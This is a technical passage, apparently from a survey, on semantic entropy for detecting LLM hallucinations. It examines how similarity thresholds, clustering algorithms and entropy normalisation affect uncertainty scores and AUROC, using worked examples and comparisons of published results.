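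Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, use a threshold for the related task of finding the steps where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. They match steps from different solutions if an entailment model gives the match a probability above the threshold. They then train a small network to give low confidence to steps that rarely occur in correct solutions. AUROC here measures how well that confidence separates correct steps from incorrect ones.

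| Sweep | Settings, from loose to strict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues, cosine distance | 0.70, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.83, 0.78, 0.72 |
| Liu and colleagues, entailment probability | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.582, 0.608, 0.662, 0.666, 0.611 |
| Hoche and colleagues, cosine similarity | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.656, 0.693, 0.724, 0.743, 0.751 |

In the first sweep, changing the cut shifts AUROC by up to 0.18. Neighbouring settings differ by at least 0.05, while the standard deviation between runs in the paper's main experiments is 0.01 to 0.02, so noise is unlikely to explain the differences. Karimi and colleagues attribute the losses to strict cuts separating paraphrases and loose cuts grouping contradictory answers together. This is plausible, but they report only AUROC for the sweep, not how often either error occurred. They call 0.35 optimal, but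 it is the only value they tested between 0.20 and 0.50, so the best cut could be anywhere in that range.

The scoring formula makes this method more sensitive to the cut than it looks. Partial membership smooths the score only while the number of groups stays the same. The score is exactly 0 with one group and usually close to its maximum of 1 with two. Suppose nine answers say Sydney and one says Canberra, and the two groups have a cosine similarity of 0.6. An answer's membership in a group is proportional to $(1+\cos)/2$, which is 1 for its own group and 0.8 for the other, so each answer belongs 56% to its own group and 44% to the other. This gives the groups weights of 0.54 and 0.46, and a normalised entropy of 0.99. If the cut rises past 0.4, the distance between the groups, the score drops from 0.99 to 0. The full method then raises the score when the groups look fragile, but it leaves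 a score of 0 unchanged. The paper's own example gives 0.55 for a nine-to-one split, but the formula yields that only if the two groups point in nearly opposite directions, which is very unlikely for two answers to the same question.

The location of the peak also depends on how answers are graded. Karimi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its cosine similarity to the reference answer reached a separate threshold. With a topic-biased encoder, that test would pass many wrong answers. Because the same embeddings are used for grading and grouping, a grouping threshold near the grading threshold may do well only because it sorts answers the same way the grading does, and the peak could move if humans graded the answers instead.

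The peak AUROC is also uncertain. At the same threshold of 0.35, the sweep gives 0.83, but the paper also reports 0.88 for the full method on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B and 0.872 with Llama-3-8B. Without the adjustment for fragile groups, the AUROC is 0.77. Karimi and colleagues don't explain the gap between 0.83 and 0.88, so the sweep is better evidence of how AUROC changes with the threshold than of how high it gets.

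Liu and colleagues describe their result as stable between 0.7 and 0.8 and worse outside that range. The stable range consists of two settings, tested with one model on one dataset. Their default of 0.7 came from earlier work, even though three of them co-wrote the position paper that criticises clustering choices for lacking external justification. The sweep supports 0.7 in this case and shows that a careless choice would have hurt performance, since AUROC is 0.08 lower at 0.5.

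Hoche and colleagues found that AUROC keeps rising up to a threshold of 0.7, the strictest they tried, though each step adds less than the one before. The average similarities from their tests suggest why. Their encoder gives the two kinds of contradictory pair averages of 0.35 and 0.45, and the two kinds of equivalent pair 0.57 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.3 joins typical pairs of all four kinds, whereas 0.7 joins only the equivalent pairs that average 0.80. The 0.57 comes from pairs of a full sentence and a bare name, which are probably rare among one model's answers to one question, so splitting them does little harm.

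The threshold also changes how much the new encoder appears to improve on the original entailment model. This score had an AUROC of 0.612 with the original model. With the new encoder, it is higher by 0.044 at a threshold of 0.3, by 0.112 at the default of 0.5 and by 0.139 at 0.7. Researchers who test each encoder at only one threshold can easily mistake a badly chosen threshold for a bad encoder.

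### Why a threshold does not transfer

Default thresholds vary between papers. Hoche and colleagues set 0.5 for cosine similarity, and Pishehvar and colleagues set 0.5 for entailment probability, both without testing other values. Liu and colleagues use 0.7 for entailment probability. McCabe and colleagues use DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points with enough neighbours inside a given radius, and set the radius to 0.075. These values are not on the same scale. An entailment probability of 0.5 means that the model rates entailment as likely as not, while a cosine similarity of 0.5 means that two vectors are 60 degrees apart, which does not by itself show whether the two answers agree.

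Even a distance between embeddings can mean two things. *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (2024), a paper on clustering students' answers, gives the conversion for vectors $x$ and $y$ of length 1:

$$\lVert x - y \rVert = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos(x, y))}$$

A radius of 0.075 admits pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.925 if it is a cosine distance, but only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.997 if it is a Euclidean distance. A developer who copies the number but applies it to the wrong distance measure gets a much stricter or looser rule than intended.

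Different encoders also give the same texts very different cosines, even when they share an architecture and differ only in additional training. Hoche and colleagues' training lowered their encoder's average cosine for contradictory pairs like the Darwin and Wallace one from 0.91 to 0.45, and raised it for equivalent pairs of a full sentence and a bare name from 0.36 to 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the original encoder joins the typical contradictory pair and splits the typical equivalent one, and the trained encoder does the reverse. A threshold for one encoder can't be converted into a threshold for the other, because they rank these kinds of pair in opposite orders.

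*Influence of various text embeddings on clustering performance in NLP* (2023) ran DBSCAN on reviews with a radius of 0.5 and got 13 clusters from one kind of embedding, 16 from another and 22 from a third. A fixed threshold is necessarily sensitive to the scale of the distances. Insensitivity to scale is one of three properties that no clustering method can have all at once, according to Kleinberg's theorem.

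Changing the format of the input may change how strict a threshold is. Pishehvar and colleagues at first wrapped each answer in a template with the words "Question" and "Answer" before passing it to their entailment model. The template lowered the probabilities of entailment even for nearly identical answers. This made the rule stricter and inflated the entropy, although the model and the threshold of 0.5 stayed the same.

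Karimi and colleagues seem to offer a counterexample, since changing the encoder moved their AUROC on TriviaQA by at most 0.005. But they do not say whether they adjusted the threshold for each encoder. If they did, the result shows only that the method works with different encoders after re-tuning, not that the same threshold works for all of them.

### Ways to choose

A developer can collect pairs of sampled answers, have people mark each pair as the same or different, and choose the threshold that misclassifies the fewest pairs. The labels don't depend on the encoder, so they can be reused when the encoder changes. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* comes close to this by basing its threshold on native speakers' evaluation.

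Labelling also requires a written definition of "the same". *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, notes that open-ended answers can be validly grouped in several ways, depending on the level of abstraction. Two answers that name different drugs of the same class may count as the same for one purpose and different for another. People can label such pairs consistently only after someone has decided which purpose applies.

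The threshold that classifies the most pairs correctly does not always produce the best groups. Suppose the labels for the Berlin answers say that dates match if the year does. At 0.70 the invented encoder gets 8 of the 45 pairs wrong, its fewest errors at any threshold. All eight errors link "1989" with "1990", which merges the ten answers into one group. At 0.80 it gets 12 pairs wrong because it does not link "1989" directly to "9 November 1989". But both are linked to "November 1989", so all 12 pairs still end up in the same group, and the groups are exactly right. A safer way to choose the threshold is to have people sort whole sets of answers, then run the complete algorithm at each threshold and compare its groups with theirs. McCabe and colleagues evaluate their method against human groupings in this way. With a radius of 0.075, it agrees with the human rater on about four pairs in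 five.

Another approach is to pick the threshold with the highest AUROC on questions with known answers. This directly optimises how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and grading one answer per question is usually less work than sorting ten by meaning. But the chosen threshold depends on the answering model, the type of question and the grader. A threshold can also raise AUROC without measuring meaning any better, for example by splitting long answers when the model tends to ramble if it is wrong. Changing the threshold also shifts the scores, so the developer has to set the decision cutoff again, for example by conformal calibration.

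The questions used to tune the threshold must not be used for the final test. Hoche and colleagues kept their default of 0.5 for this reason, although 0.7 scored 0.027 higher. They could have chosen a better threshold without using the test questions by setting aside some of their graded training questions for tuning.

Someone who replaces the encoder in a working system can set the new threshold without labels by choosing the value that joins the same share of pairs as the old one. At 0.80, for instance, the invented encoder joins 17 of the 45 Berlin pairs, or 38%, though in practice one would pool pairs from many questions. If the new encoder ranks the pairs in the same order as the old one, this method reproduces every old decision, even if the scales differ. Otherwise it matches only the number of joined pairs. Either way, it preserves the old threshold's mistakes.

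*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared DBSCAN with its own method of grouping claims by meaning, and chose a DBSCAN radius of 0.2 because it gave a similar number of clusters. The clusters were still quite different. A language model rated the coherence of DBSCAN's clusters 3.48, against 4.17 for the paper's method, which suggests that DBSCAN grouped claims too loosely. The paper's method was too strict, with a rate of claims wrongly left on their own of 13.8%, against 0.4% for DBSCAN.

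Another option is to average the score over a range of thresholds, which adds almost no computation once the program has the similarities. For the Berlin answers, the average over all thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90 is 0.52. Shifting the range changes the average gradually, whereas moving a single threshold by 0.02 changes the score either not at all or by as much as 0.55. The ends of the range are still a choice, though, and they can affect the result. The average from 0.72 to 0.92 is 0.63, which is above the 0.6 cutoff instead of below it.

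Some algorithms try many settings and keep one. HDBSCAN, which *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* uses, varies the radius and keeps the most stable clustering. Stability can be misleading with so few answers. In the Berlin example, the grouping by year persists over a threshold range of only 0.04, while the grouping into 4, 4 and 2 persists over a range of 0.11. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* picks the number of groups for each question with a standard index of how compact and well separated they are. A good overall value can hide one poor group, so the method also rejects any partition with a group whose spread exceeds a limit, which is another threshold to set.

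Labelled groups seem the best basis for setting the threshold in a new system, because they can be used to check the grouping itself and can be reused with a different encoder. The score can then be tested on held-out questions to see whether it also predicts errors. Matching the share of joined pairs is best kept for replacing the encoder in a system whose threshold someone has already checked.

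### Signs of a bad threshold

A badly wrong threshold can often be spotted without labels. If it is too strict, many questions have as many groups as answers, and the score is at its maximum even when the answers plainly agree. Pishehvar and colleagues saw this when they asked for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly said Canberra but added invented details, such as a wrong region or made-up statistics. The program put these answers in separate groups, and the normalised entropy reached 1.0. The researchers therefore reduce each answer to its final result before the comparison. Lowering the threshold might also have grouped these answers together, but it would have made contradictory answers to other questions more likely to be grouped too.

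If the threshold is too loose, the answers to most questions fall into one group and the score is 0. A confident model also produces scores of 0, because it gives the same answer every time. Groups whose answers differ in a name, a number or a date suggest that the threshold is too loose.

AUROC does not show whether the threshold is too loose or too strict. It falls towards 0.5 at both extremes, because a score that is the same for every question cannot rank them. The distribution of the number of groups is more informative, and so is reading a few dozen pairs of answers on each side of the threshold. Checking only within groups can catch wrong merges but not paraphrases that ended up in separate groups. *Calibrated?* used this kind of check on groups made by a language model, inspecting 50 of them to confirm that the members of each were similar. To find paraphrases that were separated,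 someone has to compare answers from different groups, starting with the most similar pairs.

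## Choosing the clustering algorithm

A comparison model and a threshold give a yes or no for every pair of answers. These results can conflict, and the clustering algorithm determines how to resolve the conflicts. Two algorithms can therefore group the same answers differently even when they start from identical pairwise results.

### The greedy procedure

The standard algorithm is the one Kuhn and colleagues introduced with semantic entropy. It is called greedy because it assigns each answer to a cluster once and never moves it.

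1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of the oldest group, in both directions.
3. If each implies the other, add the answer to that group and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise try the first member of the next group. If no group matches, start a new group with this answer and return to step 2.

Grouping ten answers by meaning takes nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ. The actual number is usually near the lower end. With ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.27 groups for correctly answered questions on CoQA, where the model reads a passage first. The highest average was 3.89, for wrongly answered questions on TriviaQA, where the model has no passage.

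The pseudocode in the paper omits the instruction to stop after a match, so read literally, it adds a matching answer to an existing group and also creates a new group for it. The comments beside the code make the intention clear. The text never discusses what happens when an answer matches the first members of two groups, but stopping after the first match always puts the answer in the older group.

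### Verdicts that conflict

The greedy procedure compares each answer only with the first member of each group, which works reliably only if sameness of meaning is transitive. The invented similarities for the Berlin answers are not transitive at a threshold of 0.80. "1989" matches "November 1989" (0.82), which matches "9 November 1989" (0.93), but "1989" does not match "9 November 1989" (0.74). If a model gives each of these answers once, the groups depend on which answer comes first.

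| First answer in the list | Groups | Semantic entropy (counting form, nats) | Decision at a cutoff of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "November 1989" | all three together | 0 | accept |
| "1989" | "1989" with "November 1989"; "9 November 1989" alone | 0.64 | withhold |
| "9 November 1989" | "9 November 1989" with "November 1989"; "1989" alone | 0.64 | withhold |

The three answers are independent draws from the same model, so their order is random. Rerunning the program on the same stored list gives the same score, which makes the problem easy to miss.

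The same thing happens with the full set of ten Berlin answers. Eight of them give 1989 as the year, and the result depends on which of those eight comes first. One time in eight it is "November 1989". The groups then have 8 and 2 members, the entropy is 0.50, and the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the groups have 5, 3 and 2 members or 4, 4 and 2, the entropy is 1.03 or 1.05, and the system withholds the answer.

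Logical implication is transitive, so an entailment model that made no errors would never produce such a conflict under the strict rule. Even a perfect model can produce one under the looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, where implication in one direction is enough. For example, "1989" matches both "9 November 1989" and "10 November 1989", which contradict each other. Cosine similarity with a threshold has the same weakness, because two small differences can add up to a large one.

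Real entailment models make errors. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two datasets and found that their model judged equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. If every pair had an independent 7.3% chance of error, about 19% of triples of equivalent answers would contain exactly one missed match and therefore a conflict. This figure is rough because the model rarely misjudges identical strings and tends to make the same errors on similar pairs. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words, and accuracy fell to 61% on 100 hand-labelled judgments.

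In an appendix, Kuhn and colleagues concede that their relation is not strictly transitive and that the groups might depend on the order of comparison. They noticed no problem in practice, because the equivalences usually looked clear when they inspected the outputs. This is believable for their data, where most questions had short answers and few groups. But reading a list of groups is a poor way to find order effects, since each grouping can look sensible on its own, as all three rows of the table above do.

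To test directly how much the order of the answers matters, a program can store the verdicts for all 45 pairs, then shuffle the answers, rerun the greedy procedure thousands of times and record how often the decision changes, without calling the comparison model again. It could also use the average score over all orders, which is 0.42 for the three answers. Sorting the answers alphabetically before grouping would also make the score reproducible, but the choice of order would still be arbitrary.

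### Other algorithms on the same answers

The table shows the results of other algorithms on the same invented similarities. All of them use the threshold of 0.80 except k-medoids, which has no pairwise threshold. Spectral clustering uses the yes-or-no verdicts. The correct grouping by year has clusters of 8 and 2.

| Algorithm | Added setting | Three answers | Ten answers | Semantic entropy of the ten |
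|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none, but order matters | 3, or 2 and 1 | 8, 2, or 5, 3, 2, or 4, 4, 2 | 0.50, 1.03 or 1.05 |
| Single linkage | none | 3 | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| Average linkage | none | 2, 1 | 4, 4, 2 | 1.05 |
| Complete linkage | none | 2, 1 | 4, 4, 2 | 1.05 |
| DBSCAN | minimum neighbourhood of 2 | 3 | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| DBSCAN | minimum neighbourhood of 3 | 3 | 8 and two outliers | 0, 0.50 or 0.64 |
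| k-medoids | 2, 3 or 4 groups | 2, 1 (with 2 groups) | 6, 4, or 4, 4, 2, or 4, 3, 1, 2 | 0.67, 1.05 or 1.28 |
| Spectral clustering | 2 or 3 groups | 2, 1 or 1, 1, 1 | 8, 2 or 5, 3, 2 | 0.50 or 1.03 |
| Correlation clustering | none | three-way tie | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |

**Linkage methods.** These algorithms start with every answer in its own group and repeatedly merge the two most similar groups until no similarity reaches the threshold. Single linkage measures the similarity of two groups by the most similar pair of answers between them, complete linkage by the least similar pair, and average linkage by the mean over all pairs. After "November 1989" joins "9 November 1989", the similarity of "1989" to that group is 0.82 under single linkage, 0.74 under complete linkage and 0.78 under average linkage. With a threshold between 0.78 and 0.82, only single linkage merges all three answers.

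Single linkage tends to merge too much. Suppose ten answers consist of two true groups of five, and the comparison model wrongly matches 5% of pairs with different meanings. A single wrong match among the 25 pairs between the groups joins them, which happens 72% of the time if errors are independent. Complete linkage would join them only if all 25 pairs were wrongly matched, but it tends to split too much. If all ten answers mean the same thing and the model misses 5% of matches, complete linkage keeps them in one group only if the model finds all 45 matches, which happens 10% of the time. The greedy procedure needs only nine matches and keeps the answers together 63% of the time, while single linkage almost never splits them.

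Single linkage groups the Berlin answers correctly only because it chains them through "November 1989". Under the looser entailment rule, the same chaining would merge "9 November 1989" with "10 November 1989" through "1989", even though the two dates contradict each other. Like topic bias, single linkage therefore leads to the more dangerous error, merging answers that disagree.

Average and complete linkage remove the dependence on order only when the similarities are graded. With yes-or-no verdicts, "1989" and "9 November 1989" match "November 1989" equally well, and the program has to break the tie, often by position in the list. Switching from greedy grouping to complete linkage therefore doesn't solve the problem if the verdicts are still yes-or-no. Single linkage gives the same groups in any order, whether the similarities are graded or yes-or-no.

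**DBSCAN** takes a radius and a minimum number of answers. An answer can form the core of a group only if at least that many answers, usually including itself, lie within the radius. With a minimum of 2, DBSCAN produces the same groups as single linkage. With a minimum of 3, the two "1990" answers become outliers, and the score depends on how the formula treats them. It is 0.64 if each counts as its own group, 0.50 if both count as one group, and 0 if they are left out. At a cutoff of 0.6, the system withholds the Berlin answer under the first treatment and accepts it under the other two. Common software gives all outliers the same label, so a program that only counts labels will treat unrelated outliers as one group.

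A minimum of 3 is also questionable for ten answers, because the uncertainty score has to count meanings that occur only once or twice.

**k-medoids** picks a fixed number of answers as representatives, called medoids, and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. It chooses the medoids that minimize the total distance. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* searches automatically for the number of groups, starting at two, and puts all answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical. If a model answers "Paris" five times and "It's Paris" five times, the method has to split them even though they mean the same thing, which is the problem semantic entropy was meant to fix.

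The method compares different numbers of groups using the Davies–Bouldin index, which has a related weakness. The index divides the spread within groups by the distance between them, and lower is better. If some of the ten answers are exact copies, grouping only exact copies makes every spread zero, which gives the lowest possible value. The method therefore reproduces exact string matching unless another rule stops the search earlier. That rule stops the search at a point where extra groups no longer help much, and its sensitivity is one of two settings that the method tunes. In the Berlin example, none of the available numbers of groups splits the answers into 8 and 2. With two groups, k-medoids puts "1990" with "1989".

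**Spectral clustering.** Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, cites the order dependence of the greedy procedure as a reason to use a different algorithm. A language model gives a yes or no for each pair, and the program treats the answers as points in a network with a link for every yes. It then computes the matrix $L = D - E$, where $E$ records the links and $D$ the number of links at each point, takes the first $K$ eigenvectors of $L$, and groups the answers by their coordinates in those eigenvectors. Answers with many links in common end up close together, so a single wrong link has less influence than in single linkage. (Some uncertainty scores use the eigenvalues of such a matrix directly and never form groups.)

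Liu assumes that the judge outputs "yes" with one probability for pairs of answers with the same meaning and a lower probability for all other pairs. Under this assumption and some regularity conditions, the entropy of the estimated groups converges to the entropy of the true groups as the number of answers $n$ grows. For a fixed number of groups of similar size, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

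The result is useful if the judge's errors are random, but length bias is systematic. If a judge usually fails to match short answers with long ones, short and long answers look like two real groups, and more samples only make the false division clearer. The analysis also assumes the number of groups $K$ is known. Liu suggests estimating it by cross-validation, which is hard to do well with ten answers. In the Berlin example, changing $K$ from two to three reverses the decision.

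**Correlation clustering** looks for the partition that contradicts the fewest verdicts. A partition contradicts a verdict when it separates a pair judged to match or joins a pair judged not to match. The method doesn't need the number of groups in advance. For the three answers, each partition that the greedy procedure can produce contradicts one verdict, so they tie. For the ten answers, the best partition is 5, 3 and 2, which contradicts three verdicts, while the correct grouping by year contradicts twelve. The method resolves conflicts between verdicts well, but it depends on the accuracy of the comparison model, which is wrong here about "1989" and "9 November 1989".

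Finding the best partition is computationally hard for large sets, but ten answers have only 115,975 possible partitions, so a program can check them all. The greedy procedure of Kuhn and colleagues uses the same steps as a fast approximation to correlation clustering that computer scientists had already studied. They proved that when the items are in random order, this approximation contradicts on average at most three times as many verdicts as the best partition. Sampled answers arrive in random order, so the guarantee also applies to the greedy procedure. It limits the average number of contradicted verdicts, but the score for a single question can still depend on the order in which its answers were sampled.

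### Agreement with human groups

McCabe and colleagues compared several clustering methods with one annotator's grouping of answers by meaning. They prompted GPT-4-turbo to write questions with more than one correct answer, such as a request for a piece of classical music by Beethoven, and a person removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer. The resulting set, POTATO, has 131 questions. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator grouped the answers. The table covers the questions for which the annotator found more than one group.

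| Comparison model | Algorithm | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | greedy | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment model, without the question | greedy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings | DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings | DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings | DBSCAN, radius 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
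| Embeddings | DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings | HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the method and the annotator both group together or both keep apart. The Fowlkes–Mallows index leaves out pairs that both keep apart. It combines the share of the method's grouped pairs that the annotator also grouped with the share of the annotator's grouped pairs that the method also grouped. Normalised mutual information measures how much information one grouping gives about the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

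The Fowlkes–Mallows index penalizes excessive merging only lightly. If a method puts all ten Berlin answers in one group and a person groups them by year, the index is still 0.80 and the pairwise agreement 0.64, although the method has found no structure and the mutual information is 0. The row for a radius of 0.15 shows a similar pattern.

The answers are the same in every row, but the greedy and embedding rows differ in both the comparison model and the algorithm. The first two rows both use the greedy procedure and differ only in the comparison model. HDBSCAN and DBSCAN use the same embeddings, so comparing them shows the effect of the algorithm. That effect is large, with pairwise agreement of 0.69 for HDBSCAN and 0.82 for DBSCAN at its best radius. HDBSCAN sets a minimum group size, so it may have treated rare meanings as outliers. But DBSCAN with a radius of 0.15 does even worse than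 HDBSCAN on two of the three measures, so a badly chosen radius can hurt results as much as a badly chosen algorithm.

Greedy entailment and well-tuned DBSCAN could form different groups despite their similar results. Two methods that agree with a person on 85% and 82% of pairs could disagree with each other on between 3% and 33% of them. The experiment also used one annotator and 100 answers per question. With ten answers, each wrong placement changes the entropy far more.

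### Changing the algorithm in a working score

Agreement with people matters only insofar as it improves the uncertainty score, and several papers report how a different grouping affects AUROC. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* kept the ten sampled answers but replaced the entailment model with a sentence encoder and the greedy procedure with k-medoids. AUROC rose in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and fell in the other four. The mean change was +0.005, and individual changes ranged from −0.014 to +0.023. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 for the individual AUROC results.

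Even this small gain may not come from the algorithm. The new method has two settings, tuned for each model and dataset by choosing the combination with the highest AUROC out of 450. This tuning requires graded answers, which ordinary semantic entropy does not need. The safest conclusion is that two very different ways of grouping give nearly the same AUROC on these data. The models were prompted to answer as briefly as possible, which leaves few paraphrases for k-medoids to split.

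*HEDGE* also compares entailment with embeddings, but it merges all linked answers in both cases, so the algorithm stays almost the same. The entailment version adds a filter against contradictions, and only the embedding version has a threshold tuned for AUROC. The experiments give 48 results for semantic entropy, covering every combination of three models that answer questions about medical images, two datasets, four prompts that control answer length, and two ways of comparing answers (with or without the question).

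| Type of answer | Entailment ahead | Mean lead of entailment in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal label | 5 of 12 | 0.004 |
| Clinical phrase | 8 of 12 | 0.034 |
| Default prompt | 10 of 12 | 0.037 |
| One sentence | 12 of 12 | 0.051 |

Entailment's AUROC is 0.031 higher than that of embeddings on average, even though the tuning favours embeddings, and its lead grows with answer length. Individual results range from a lead of 0.143 for entailment to one of 0.121 for embeddings. Changing the comparison model while keeping the algorithm nearly fixed therefore changed AUROC far more than changing both did in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, but the data and models differ too much to say why.

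*HEDGE* also makes chaining more likely because it clusters 21 answers at once: one baseline answer, ten answers to the original image and ten to distorted versions. Semantic entropy uses only the ten answers to the original image, but an answer to a distorted image can link two of them that do not match each other. Adding the distorted images can therefore lower semantic entropy without changing any of the answers used to calculate it.

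*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects. It replaces entailment-only grouping with a sequence of steps. The program first merges identical answers, then pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.92, then pairs with a high enough entailment score. Finally, it reconsiders borderline pairs and splits or merges groups if doing so sufficiently improves a combined measure of similarity within groups and contradiction between them.

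| Dataset | Model | Entailment-only grouping | Hybrid grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with the passage | Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.730 |
| SQuAD, with the passage | Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| SQuAD, without the passage | Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| SQuAD, without the passage | Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.870 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.833 |

Both columns use the semantic entropy formula, so the gains of 0.016 to 0.173 come from the grouping. But the hybrid method also adds embeddings to the comparison, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the algorithm. The final step is closest to a pure change of algorithm, and it adds only 0.005 to 0.022 in the full method, which also paraphrases the question. The two largest gains occur where the model is given the passage and rarely makes mistakes. With 500 questions per dataset, those AUROC values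 depend on few wrong answers.

Tong and colleagues' method has at least eight numerical settings, while the original procedure has none. They test how their results depend on the number of paraphrases, the number of samples and the temperature, but not on these eight. A method that makes the groups more accurate on average can still make the score harder to reproduce, because another team has more values to copy or to choose differently.

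### Grouping tokens instead of answers

*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) has the most systematic test of clustering settings, but for a different kind of score, which needs only one answer per question. Before any question is asked, the method sorts the model's whole vocabulary into 16,000 clusters by meaning, so that "TV" and "television" fall into the same one. It leaves out numerals because numbers with similar embeddings are not equal, as with "1989" and "1990" in the example of the invented encoder.

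At each position in the answer, the program adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster as the chosen token. If "TV" and "television" are in that cluster and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, they add 0.9 to the sum. The sum also includes the probabilities of tokens that match the beginning of the remaining text, such as "tele" when the answer continues with "television". The uncertainty score is 1 minus the product of these sums over all positions.

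Cao and colleagues changed one clustering setting at a time while keeping the answers, models and formula fixed. The table shows the largest change in AUROC across six models and three datasets.

| Setting | Default | Alternative | Largest change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | agglomerative (repeated merging) | k-means | 0.004 |
| Distance | cosine | Euclidean | 0.000 |
| Number of clusters | 16,000 | 8,000 or 12,000 | 0.001 |
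| Embedding | input and output vectors | only one of them | 0.008 |
| Linkage | complete | average | 0.002 |
| Linkage | complete | single | 0.136 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that, apart from single linkage, the settings hardly matter, but two of their results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The first is that cosine and Euclidean distance gave identical results. This had to happen if the vectors have length 1, because the two distances then rank all pairs in the same order, and complete linkage with a fixed number of clusters depends only on that order. The second is on TriviaQA, where removing the embedding clusters lowers AUROC by at most 0.009, so small changes to them could hardly have mattered. Natural Questions is a better test because the clusters contribute 0.023 to 0.050 there. No alternative except single linkage changes AUROC on it by more than 0.008.

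Single linkage lowers AUROC by 0.072 on average. With Llama-3-8B and the three Qwen models, it performs worse on every dataset than using no embedding clusters, while Mistral-7B is almost unaffected. The likely cause is chaining, in which a series of small steps through a vocabulary of up to 152,064 tokens can connect unrelated tokens. The score then counts their probability as support for the answer.

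The insensitivity to the other settings probably does not extend to sampled answers. A wrong merge in the vocabulary matters only if the model gives both tokens a noticeable probability at the same position, which is rare for unrelated words. With ten sampled answers, every wrong merge or split moves at least a tenth of the weight in the counting form. The risk of chaining is more likely to extend to sampled answers because it comes from how single linkage works, although ten answers have far fewer possible links than a vocabulary.

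For a system with graded similarities, average linkage is a reasonable starting point. It doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance, its result doesn't depend on the order of the answers unless there are ties, and one wrong match can't join two large groups. With an entailment model, it requires all 90 runs for ten answers, whereas the greedy procedure often needs only about 20. A developer who keeps the greedy procedure for that reason can compute all the pairs for a few hundred questions and shuffle the answers to check how many decisions depend on their order.

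## Turning the groups into a number

Two programs can form the same groups and still produce different scores if they use different formulas to reduce the group sizes to one number. The formula also determines how much a grouping error distorts the score.

### The cost of a wrong merge or split

Suppose an algorithm wrongly merges two groups that hold shares $p$ and $q$ of the answers. In the sum for semantic entropy, a single term $-(p+q)\ln(p+q)$ replaces the terms $-p\ln p$ and $-q\ln q$, so the score falls by

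$$(p+q)\,h\!\left(\frac{p}{p+q}\right), \qquad h(x) = -x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of a choice between two options, which peaks at 0.693 when both are equally likely. The other groups do not affect the loss. Wrongly splitting a group raises the score by as much as merging the parts again would lower it.

The strict grouping splits the Berlin answers into groups of 4, 3, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.28. Merging "November 1989" with "9 November 1989" lowers the score by 0.225, adding "1989" to that group lowers it by another 0.555, and adding "1990" removes the remaining 0.500.

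| Wrong split, with ten answers in total | Rise in semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 into 9 and 1 | 0.325 |
| 10 into 5 and 5 | 0.693 |
| 5 into 4 and 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 into 1 and 1 | 0.139 |

Mistakenly separating one answer raises the uncertainty score more than twice as much when all ten answers agree as when it splits a group of two. Models tend to be more consistent when they are right, so these mistakes distort the scores of correct answers most. With a cutoff of 0.6, a question whose ten answers all agree stays below the cutoff if one answer is wrongly separated. If two are, the score exceeds the cutoff when they land in separate groups (8, 1 and 1 gives 0.639) but not when they land together (8 and 2 gives 0.500).

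These figures are for the counting form. In the probability-weighted form, how far a stray answer moves the score depends on the probability the model gave it. McCabe and colleagues compared the group weights from the two forms for five models and four datasets. On average, turning one set into the other would require moving between 0.1% and 5.3% of the weight to different groups, or at most about half an answer in ten. These averages include questions with only one group, where the two forms cannot differ, so the average gap is larger on the other questions.

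### Dividing by a logarithm

Many developers rescale the entropy to run from 0 to 1. Karimi and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of groups, and Pishehvar and colleagues by the logarithm of the number of answers. The table applies both conventions to plain group shares. (Karimi and colleagues use partial memberships, which change the shares but not the divisor.)

| Group sizes | Entropy (nats) | Divided by log of number of groups | Divided by log of number of answers |
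|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.325 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 8, 2 | 0.500 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 5, 5 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
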